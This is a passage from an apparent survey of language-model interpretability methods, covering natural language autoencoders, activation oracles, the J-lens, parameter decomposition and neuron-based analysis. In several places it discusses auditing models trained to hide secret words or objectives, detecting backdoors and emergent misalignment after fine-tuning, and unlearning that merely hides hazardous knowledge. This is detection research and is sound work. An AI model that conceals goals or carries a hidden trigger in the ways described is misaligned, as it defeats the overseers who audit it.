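An auditor usually has the transcript, so a fair baseline is a capable model that reads it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in ordinary use and tested its causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

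They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. Opus did no better with an NLA, an SAE or a question-answering model than with the transcript alone. The NLA's descriptions almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed it.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same tools work in audits of specially trained models because a hidden objective or secret word stands out as a concept that is absent from the prompt. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt, among many other things the description might mention.

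In one of Anthropic's case studies, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Karvonen and colleagues report that Opus could guess this cause, and those of three other published cases, from a description of the behaviour alone. The NLA may still have helped the researchers choose among the possible causes.

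Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B usually predicted an author's age or native language, or the period of a book, more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The activations therefore held information that was missing from the model's direct answers. Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so on these tasks the descriptions help only if no stronger model is available.

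### Models that answer questions about activations

Earlier methods train a model to answer specific questions about an activation. LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains on activations paired with questions and answers (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Researchers first prompt a model to have a known property, for example by telling it to talk about quantum mechanics, so that they know the right answers. They record its activations during the conversation, and another language model writes the questions and answers.

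In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on more varied data, including yes-or-no classification and predicting the text around an activation. Each kind of data they added improved the results. In their main example, another model had learned to give hints about the word "tree" without ever saying it, and the oracle named the word when asked.

An oracle answers the question it is asked, while an NLA may never mention the subject. But supervised training requires answers that researchers already know, and the question can suggest an answer. An oracle that is asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian could guess yes, so an unprompted mention of Russian from an NLA is stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by about 10%. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026)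 notes that an oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text, without reading anything about the model's own reasoning.

### The J-lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, turns activations into words without training a second model. Its Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is based on the average effect of a layer's activation on the model's output. For layer ℓ, the researchers compute

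J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

a matrix of how much small changes to the activation at token t change the last layer's activation at the same or a later token t′. The average E covers many pairs of tokens in 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary, and researchers read the highest-scoring ones. The older logit lens skips J_ℓ and applies the output step directly, which works less well in early layers.

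Averaging keeps effects that hold across contexts. If a direction raises the score of "nine" by 2 per unit in half of all contexts and has no effect in the rest, its average effect is 1. If it raises the score by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the rest, the average is zero and the lens doesn't show the effect.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the copied sentence, the lens showed "arithmetic" in early layers, then "nine", then "seven". In another test, Claude had to think of a sport and name it. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction, Claude's answer changed from soccer to rugby.

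The J-lens is a kind of dictionary with one direction for each token, so researchers can count, compare and edit its entries. Its labels come from the vocabulary, not from a second model that could make up an explanation. But the basic version has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens, and a single word such as "fake" can be ambiguous. A sparse combination of its directions also accounts for at most 10% of an activation's variance. That small part matters for what Claude can report. When researchers swapped it, a new answer moved into the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the concept's representation. Still, an SAE covers much more of the activation, including information that the model may use without being able to put it into words.

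### Text compared with a dictionary

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that an SAE applies simple operations to an activation, so it has less capacity to invent things. A verbaliser is a whole language model, so it could draw inferences that the model under study never made, and nobody can trace its sentences back to particular parts of the activation. But a verbaliser may be able to read information that isn't stored along directions, which SAEs and linear probes would miss.

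Text descriptions can also help compare models. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted a model's activations from those of versions trained to conceal a secret word. An NLA's description of the difference revealed the word for most of these versions.

Compute is a larger obstacle. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, for one layer. The NLA then generates about 500 tokens per activation, so describing the activation at every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens. An SAE needs only one encoding step per activation.

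Researchers can save compute by describing fewer activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) generated 4.7 million descriptions to find out which less compute-intensive signals predict where a description will be useful. Bazzani and Mossing instead averaged activations over several tokens before describing them. A feature present throughout a 64-token window keeps its strength in the average, but one present on a single token falls to 1/64 of its strength. In their tests, averaging helped reveal that a model had made up a fact, which affected a whole passage, but made it harder to find a secret word.

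Researchers can also form a hypothesis from text descriptions and check it with a dictionary. In one of Anthropic's tests, a calculator tool gave Opus 4.6 the wrong answer to a sum, 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question, and they influenced its answer more strongly than a latent for the tool's result did.

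## Decomposing weights instead of activations

Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders start from activations, which are the results of a model's computation. Parameter decomposition instead splits up the weights that do the computing. This might avoid mistaking patterns in the data for parts of the model. Lee Sharkey's group developed the approach, first at Apollo Research and then at Goodfire.

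### Three aims

One can write all of a model's weights as a single long list of numbers. A component is another list of the same length. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for components that meet three aims:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: the model needs as few of them as possible to produce its output on any given input.
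- Simplicity: each component spans few layers and has a low rank in each weight matrix. (A matrix of rank one reads a single direction and writes a single direction.)

The earlier example of three features in a plane shows what such components look like. Let W be the matrix whose columns are the directions w₁, w₂ and w₃. The toy network compresses its input x to Wx and outputs ReLU(WᵀWx). Each natural component keeps one column of W and sets the other two to zero. The components add up to W, and each has rank one.

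When only feature 1 is present, the ReLU removes the interference and the full network outputs (1, 0, 0). Deleting the other two columns doesn't change this output, so the network needs only one component for this input. Standard ways of factoring a matrix could not find these three components, because they return at most two components for a matrix with two rows, like W.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

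Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), introduced by Braun and colleagues, uses gradients to estimate how much each component of a network's weights contributes to the output on a given input. It keeps the k components with the highest estimates, deletes the rest, and trains the remaining ones to reproduce the original output. A second loss penalises any difference between the components' sum and the original weights, and a third pushes active components towards low rank.

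APD has three practical problems. Each component is as large as the whole model, so 10,000 components for a model with 67 million weights would take 670 billion numbers. The researcher has to choose k in advance, and the results are very sensitive to it. Gradients can also give a poor estimate of the effect of deleting a component. If an attention head gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change in its inputs has almost no effect, but deleting the component responsible could redirect its attention completely.

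### Stochastic parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, address all three problems. Their method, SPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices,

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ,

where v_c is the direction that each one reads and u_c the direction it writes. They call these subcomponents, because a complete mechanism may need several of them, possibly in different layers. For a matrix with 768 rows and columns, a subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers instead of about 590,000. A matrix can have more subcomponents than dimensions, as superposition requires.

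Small trained networks estimate each subcomponent's causal importance g on each input. A value of 1 means that the model needs the whole subcomponent, and a value of 0 means that one could remove any amount of it without changing the output. SPD then draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r.

If g is 1, the subcomponent keeps its full strength. If g is 0.6, it keeps between 60% and 100%, and if g is 0, it can keep anywhere from 0% to 100%.

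Training minimises four losses:

- the difference between the subcomponents' sum and the original weights;
- the change in the model's output when every layer uses these random multipliers;
- the same change when only one layer at a time uses them, which gives a less noisy training signal;
- the sum of the importance values, each raised to a power.

Without the penalty on importance values, the estimating networks could assign high importance to everything. Because SPD penalizes these values rather than the size of the weights, it avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes in SAEs.

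### Why partial ablation tests more

Switching off all the unimportant parts at once tests only one altered version of the model. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 1, and a decomposition splits this weight into 1, 5 and −5. Switching off the last two parts together changes nothing because they cancel out, so they would pass this test as unimportant. Multiplying each of them by a separate random number reveals the cancellation. With 0.8 and 0.3, for example, the layer multiplies its input by 1 + 4 − 1.5 = 3.5 instead of 1.

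Random ablation also discourages feature splitting. Suppose a layer copies a two-dimensional activation unchanged. Two rank-one parts are enough, but most inputs need both. A decomposition could appear sparser by using three parts, each reading and writing one of the triangle's directions. For an input along w₁ = (1, 0), the matching part alone gives the right output. But if random ablation leaves the part for w₂ on as well, the output becomes (1.25, −0.43), which has the wrong length and direction.

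Braun and colleagues had argued that splitting would fail simply because the parts must add up to the original weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a later Goodfire paper by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), gives a counterexample. One could create a separate component for every training example, each producing the right output by itself, and add one leftover component that corrects the sum and never counts as important. This lookup table would meet the faithfulness requirement and still produce the right output when every component except the important one is switched off, but it would reveal nothing about the model. Ablating the components in other combinations detects this kind of false decomposition.

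### Recovering known mechanisms

Both methods recovered the columns of W in trained versions of the superposition model. The table compares each true column with the closest one that each method found. For a perfect match, cosine similarity and relative length are both 1.

| Toy model | APD: similarity | APD: length | SPD: similarity | SPD: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
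| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with a copying layer | Failed | Failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with a copying layer | Failed | Failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

The copying layer passes the compressed activation on unchanged, so it is a direct test for splitting. In the two-dimensional case, SPD used only two subcomponents of noticeable size for this layer, the fewest that can copy the activation.

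The right answer was less certain in another toy model, which uses 50 neurons to approximate 100 functions, each of which turns an input x into x + ReLU(x). Both methods split the neurons' input weights into 100 parts, one per function. For the output weights, APD also found about 100 parts, but SPD found a single block of rank 50. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey had not known beforehand which result to expect, but concluded that SPD was right and that APD was wrong because k was badly chosen. Their conclusion is plausible, but this model gives weaker evidence that SPD recovers the right parts than the superposition model does.

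### A small language model

The 2026 paper applies a third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices but not the embeddings. They started with 38,912 subcomponents. Of these, 9,972 remained in use, and an average token needed 205.

Random ablation rarely finds the most damaging combinations, so VPD also searches for them with gradient steps and trains the decomposition to withstand them. It penalizes subcomponents that are important too often, because a rank-one matrix can merge two unrelated circuits that the model never uses at the same time. Some subcomponents still seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether their input was positive or negative.

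The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts of the decomposition in use. The last column gives the fraction of training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Weights in use | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random partial ablation | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
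| Only subcomponents with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A decomposition with every subcomponent therefore leaves almost no error, but the error grows when researchers keep only the few that are supposed to matter. The SAE for GPT-4 scored 10% on a similar measure, but it replaced only one layer, while VPD replaces nearly the whole network. This comparison is loose because the two models differ in size and their developers may not have used training compute equally efficiently.

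Deliberately chosen ablations do much more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two models predict identical probabilities. It was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore wrecks the model.

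This matters because researchers want to combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model. If one set of subcomponents explains one input and another set explains a second, the two sets together should still work for both inputs. But complete robustness may be too strict a requirement. Suppose 10,000 unused circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 to an output at random. Their total is typically around 1 in size, but a search that keeps only the positive ones can raise it to about 50. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't have a fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

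### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers with either VPD's important subcomponents or transcoders. With each method's usual training, VPD raised the model's loss less at a given level of sparsity, whether they measured sparsity by active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP layer or active parameters. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to match each layer separately, so the researchers also trained transcoders on the final output.

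The best transcoders that learned from the original model's activations then overtook VPD, raising the loss by about 0.2 compared with VPD's 0.42. But when each transcoder instead received activations that contained the errors of earlier ones, they raised the loss by about 3, while VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in both conditions. The transcoders seem to have learned to work together under one set of conditions, so their better scores are not evidence that each imitates its layer faithfully.

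In a test of interpretability, a language model had to pick the one example out of five that did not activate a subcomponent or latent. VPD's subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder latents once importance values below 0.1 were ignored.

VPD has a clearer advantage in attention layers, because a subcomponent can span several heads. In one layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of subcomponents that directs attention to recent tokens. Removing the pair's contribution to the attention scores eliminated this behaviour in every head that had shown it clearly. Both subcomponents are important on more than 96% of tokens. According to the discussion under *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, VPD would have trouble separating circuits that share a layer and are used on every token, since no input would allow ablating one without the others.

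Editing a model also means changing its weights. Bushnaq and colleagues chose an editing task that looked easy for their method, and rewrote one subcomponent by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with "o". Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. Fine-tuning on only 10 examples caused more side effects than the manual edit on text in general, though fewer near the emoticons.

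### Splitting, absorption and random seeds

Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of subcomponents available to VPD by a factor of eight, but the number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used nearly all the latents available to them. This is good evidence that VPD avoids ordinary feature splitting.

Absorption could still occur. Suppose a layer reads the earlier example's "starts with S" direction s and writes u, and reads its "short" direction t and writes v. Its matrix is usᵀ + vtᵀ, and the word "short", whose activation is s + t, needs both parts. But the same matrix is also equal to

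u(s − t)ᵀ + (u + v)tᵀ.

Now "short" needs only the part that reads t, because s − t again gives zero for that word. Other words that start with S need only the part that reads s − t. The parts still have rank one and add up exactly to the original, and partly ablating the part a word does not need changes nothing. The losses are therefore lower when the general part is inactive on "short", as they are in an SAE. This works only if the two features keep a fixed ratio of strengths, so it may be less common in real models, but adversarial ablation would not detect it.

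VPD's subcomponents also vary more between random seeds than the latents of ordinary transcoders do. The directions that subcomponents write had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 with their closest match in another run, compared with 0.81 for ordinary per-layer transcoders and 0.44 for those trained on the final output. When the comparison covered both what each subcomponent reads and what it writes, the similarity was 0.28, and grouping related subcomponents into larger components raised it only to 0.32. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

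They also acknowledge that low rank and infrequent use are only stand-ins for simplicity, much as sparsity is a stand-in for interpretability in SAEs. Knowing which weights a model uses on an input does not explain what its neurons compute with them. The graphs they built from subcomponents show how strongly one part influences another, but such a graph alone is not enough to calculate the model's output.

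### Training models with mostly zero weights

One can also train a model to be less tangled from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), training transformers to predict Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many channels.

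They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed each node outside the circuit at that node's average activation. Circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

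The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network, so someone might have found it without knowing the task.

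Gao and colleagues used a circuit for closing nested lists to predict when the model would make a mistake. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging an open-bracket signal over all the preceding tokens, then compares the average with a threshold. If the threshold were 0.15, two open brackets among 10 tokens would average 0.2, and the model would correctly close both. Among 40 tokens they would average 0.05, and the model would wrongly close just one. The complete model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

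A correct prediction about unusual inputs is stronger evidence than the pruning test because it doesn't depend on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. The pruning test fixes everything outside the circuit at once, and *linkpost interpreting language model parameters* argues that VPD's adversarial ablations cast doubt on most methods for finding such subnetworks.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but makes it less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrinks its circuits and makes it more capable. Some concepts in the sparse models are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026),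 reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

To study an existing model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the existing model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon. Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so it can also have reconstruction error.

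### Distance from large models

Researchers have trained SAEs on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, but weight-based methods have only been used on much smaller models. Braun and colleagues used APD only on toy models. Other researchers have applied SPD to a single layer of GPT-2 small. VPD's model has 67 million parameters, about a four-hundredth as many as the largest Gemma 3 model, which has public SAEs. The VPD team nevertheless calls its approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in an announcement narrated on LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026).

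Compute alone may not prevent that. The network that estimates causal importance in VPD has roughly 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model being decomposed. Training it took about twice the compute of training the model, not counting the ablated runs. If the total stayed at a few times the model's training compute, it would be far below the estimate for billion-latent SAEs on every layer of Llama, which is several hundred times Llama's training compute. But those SAEs would be meant to find very rare concepts. Nobody knows how many subcomponents VPD would need for a large model, or whether the adversarial search would still work.

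Weight-sparse training is unlikely ever to reach the largest models. Gao and colleagues have not yet gone beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3 and look for patterns that larger models share.

Both groups also propose narrowing the task, as specialised SAEs do. One could decompose only the weights that a model uses on a particular kind of text, or train a bridged sparse model only on examples of deception or refusal.

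## Going back to individual neurons

Parameter decomposition and dictionary learning both require researchers to train a second set of parts and then check whether they match the model. Nick Cammarata argued in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this extra work may be unnecessary because a network's own neurons are mostly readable. Cammarata works at Goodfire and co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that introduced the idea of superposition. He calls his essay a working hypothesis, and thinks that he and much of the field misread the original evidence. In his view, most neurons in current models have one main function, and those with several usually have them for reasons other than superposition.

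### The vision examples again

In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a pure car neuron seemed to spread its signal over dog neurons in the next layer. They thought the network was storing the car signal in a combination of unrelated neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network reads that combination. Packing features together saves space only if something can separate them again, as the ReLU readout does in the triangle example. He attributes the circuit to ordinary generalisation and composition. He never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no second published example.

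Researchers also found InceptionV1's last layer almost unreadable. Cammarata blames weak tools and architectural problems that made the late layers overflow. He finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret in a model with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data.

He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, and the larger ones had neurons for specific cars. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network with too few neurons should instead start combining unrelated things. This is better evidence than the reread circuit, because here the two accounts predict different results.

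However, readable neurons may leave out some of a model's features. *Softmax linear units*, an earlier paper from Anthropic, reported that a new activation function made many more neurons in language models interpretable with little loss in performance. It also found some evidence that the change made certain features clearer by hiding others. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations of the image classifier AlexNet than neurons did. Cammarata could also attribute this result to the architecture, since AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1.

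### One job per pole

Many current language models use gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights, g and u. For an input x, the neuron's activation is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x),

and the layer adds a times the neuron's output direction w to the residual stream. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns very negative ones into almost zero. If g · x is 3 and u · x is −2, the activation is about −5.7, so the neuron writes a multiple of −w. Cammarata calls the positive and negative sides of a neuron its poles and counts them separately.

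He estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. By contrast, the median neuron in the one-layer transformer of *Towards Monosemanticity* scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

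Part of the difference arises because he counts poles rather than neurons. A neuron with a different job on each pole has two jobs, but it adds two single-job poles to his total. If a neuron's two poles were independent, 90% of poles having one main job would mean that only 81% of neurons had one main job on each pole.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and extends during training to related things, then to things related to those. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and followed the least readable neurons he could find, they were also extending to related things.

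Someone looking at a finished model can connect almost any two concepts with a plausible chain of associations, so watching a neuron acquire them in order during training is better evidence that they are related. But even when that order makes sense, a researcher who sees the neuron activate still has to find out whether the text contains "iy" or "do it yourself".

The 90% figure also depends on how weak an activation one counts. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against treating the number as precise. When he looked only at strong activations in small samples, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, which is a looser standard than having one job. He also found that tools can make a neuron appear to have more jobs than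 it does. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

### Goodfire's measurements

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea in more detail on one mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Its MLP layers contain many small networks called experts. A router chooses a few of them for each token, and a shared expert also runs on every token. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. When the researchers kept only the 320 strongest on each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

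Tigges and colleagues call this effect modest, but a small percentage increase in loss can correspond to a lot of training. On the invented loss curve used earlier for SAEs, raising a loss of 3.0 by 2.9% is equivalent to training with about a third of the compute, though the curve for this model may be quite different. Still, the result shows that most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

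To find out what a neuron does, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They then grouped these small circuits into modes, which are the neuron's distinct roles. Most neurons had a single mode, or one with far more causal effect than the others. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

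AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. This recovered 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron.
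- A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Random text makes for an easy test of a neuron's description, as it did for SAE labels, because a description that is too broad can still pass. Accuracy of 95% can also mean many false alarms when a neuron is rarely active. If the neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not it fires, the neuron will be active in only about 2% of the passages the judge flags.

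The simulation is a harder test because the guesses have to work inside the model. It resembles the test Gao proposed for ambitious interpretability, but it covers only one neuron at a time. Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and at most 0.008 of that increase can be reversed in the range under study. A score of 73% then means the simulation lowers the loss by about 0.006. Simulating thousands of neurons together could cause larger errors, since each one's mistakes would change the inputs of later neurons.

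The writing test shows that a description identifies something that strongly excites the neuron, but it would not reveal a second role the description leaves out.

### More neurons in larger models

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), compared 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model must keep on every token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

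Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose. The table covers the four families of dense models, which have no separate experts.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
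| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For the largest Gemma model, this comes to about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers, or about 286,000 in total. An SAE usually describes a layer with dozens or hundreds of latents per token, although it often damages the model's predictions more. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, nobody could read 286,000 labels for one token, so researchers would still need a way to select or group the neurons.

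inneratom-ai also questions the count for Goodfire's model, which left the shared expert untouched. Once the shared expert is included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together is more efficient and brings the share needed down to 12%.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert only tokens about cooking, a neuron in that expert can seem specific to cooking without distinguishing cooking from other topics. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with k-means clustering made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. It is unknown whether this happens in Goodfire's model, since its choice of experts depends much less on the token.

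These results concern how many neurons a model needs, not what they mean, so they don't contradict the estimate that 90% of poles have one main job. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test that estimate.

### What a neuron writes

Most earlier work judged neurons by the text that activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead looked at what neurons add to the model's output. They used the J-lens, which shows the words that a neuron's output direction makes more likely.

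One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and each time it promotes the word "John". It looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs alone, and the automated description of those inputs doesn't mention "John".

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron with two roles can still pass this test if it performs them on different tokens. The J-lens can also miss information that the model doesn't express in words.

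Researchers also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This makes it easier to follow a concept through the model, since they don't need new labels for every layer. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons without being mixed with unrelated facts.

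Whether the "John" neuron has one meaning depends on the definition. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria that researchers use: a unit responds to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role, or cannot be split into smaller parts. The "John" neuron does badly on coherent inputs but, on this evidence, well on playing a single causal role. Cammarata and his critics could therefore agree on what a neuron does and still disagree on whether it has one meaning.

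An output direction may not have a fixed meaning either. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but steer towards an unrelated third task when added together. These results show that a model can respond to the same direction in very different ways, so researchers should test a neuron's effect at its natural strengths. Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, however, and ordinary neurons may not.

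### Circuits, detection and steering

Researchers can reduce the number of neurons they have to read by focusing on one particular output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026) uses gradients to estimate each neuron's effect on that output. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 2, and raising it increases the model's preference for "is" over "are" at a rate of 0.3 per unit, its estimated contribution is 0.6. The researchers keep the neurons with the largest estimates and test them by changing their activations.

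About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement. This is compatible with the much larger counts from inneratom-ai, because choosing between two verb forms needs far less of the model than predicting every kind of text. In these tests, circuits of neurons were about as sparse as circuits of SAE latents.

The researchers also repeated the task of naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from the city to its state, and could use them to steer the model. Lindsey and colleagues had found a similar intermediate step in Claude with a cross-layer transcoder. Finding it in neurons too suggests that it isn't an artifact of the transcoder.

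Neuron circuits need no extra training and have no reconstruction error, so they avoid two major problems with transcoder graphs. They still leave attention unexplained, because attention layers have no neurons. Researchers at Transluce, the laboratory behind this work, have also found that neuron descriptions and circuits are not enough to explain complex behaviour. A lie or a plan can extend over hundreds of tokens, each with its own circuit, unlike a verb ending, which depends on one choice at a single token.

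Neurons may be useful for safety work even without a complete explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activate them most and their J-lens words. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They share this weakness with SAE probes, which did worse than linear probes at this kind of task.

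Neurons worked better for steering. Shone and Dunlap added neurons' output directions to the residual stream and changed models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Setting language-specific neurons had also worked well in CLaS-Bench. A neuron's direction is ready-made, which is convenient when someone has no examples to train on.

Neurons are especially convenient for studying fine-tuning, since the model has the same neurons before and after. Shone and Dunlap compared them one by one in models with three kinds of problem introduced by fine-tuning: backdoors (hidden responses to a trigger), emergent misalignment (training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to other kinds), and subliminal learning (a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs). The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Fine-tuning seemed to reuse functions the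 neurons already had, which would explain why neuron labels from the original model remain useful.

They also examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Where the forgetting generalised to new questions, it seemed to work like a backdoor triggered by the forbidden subject.

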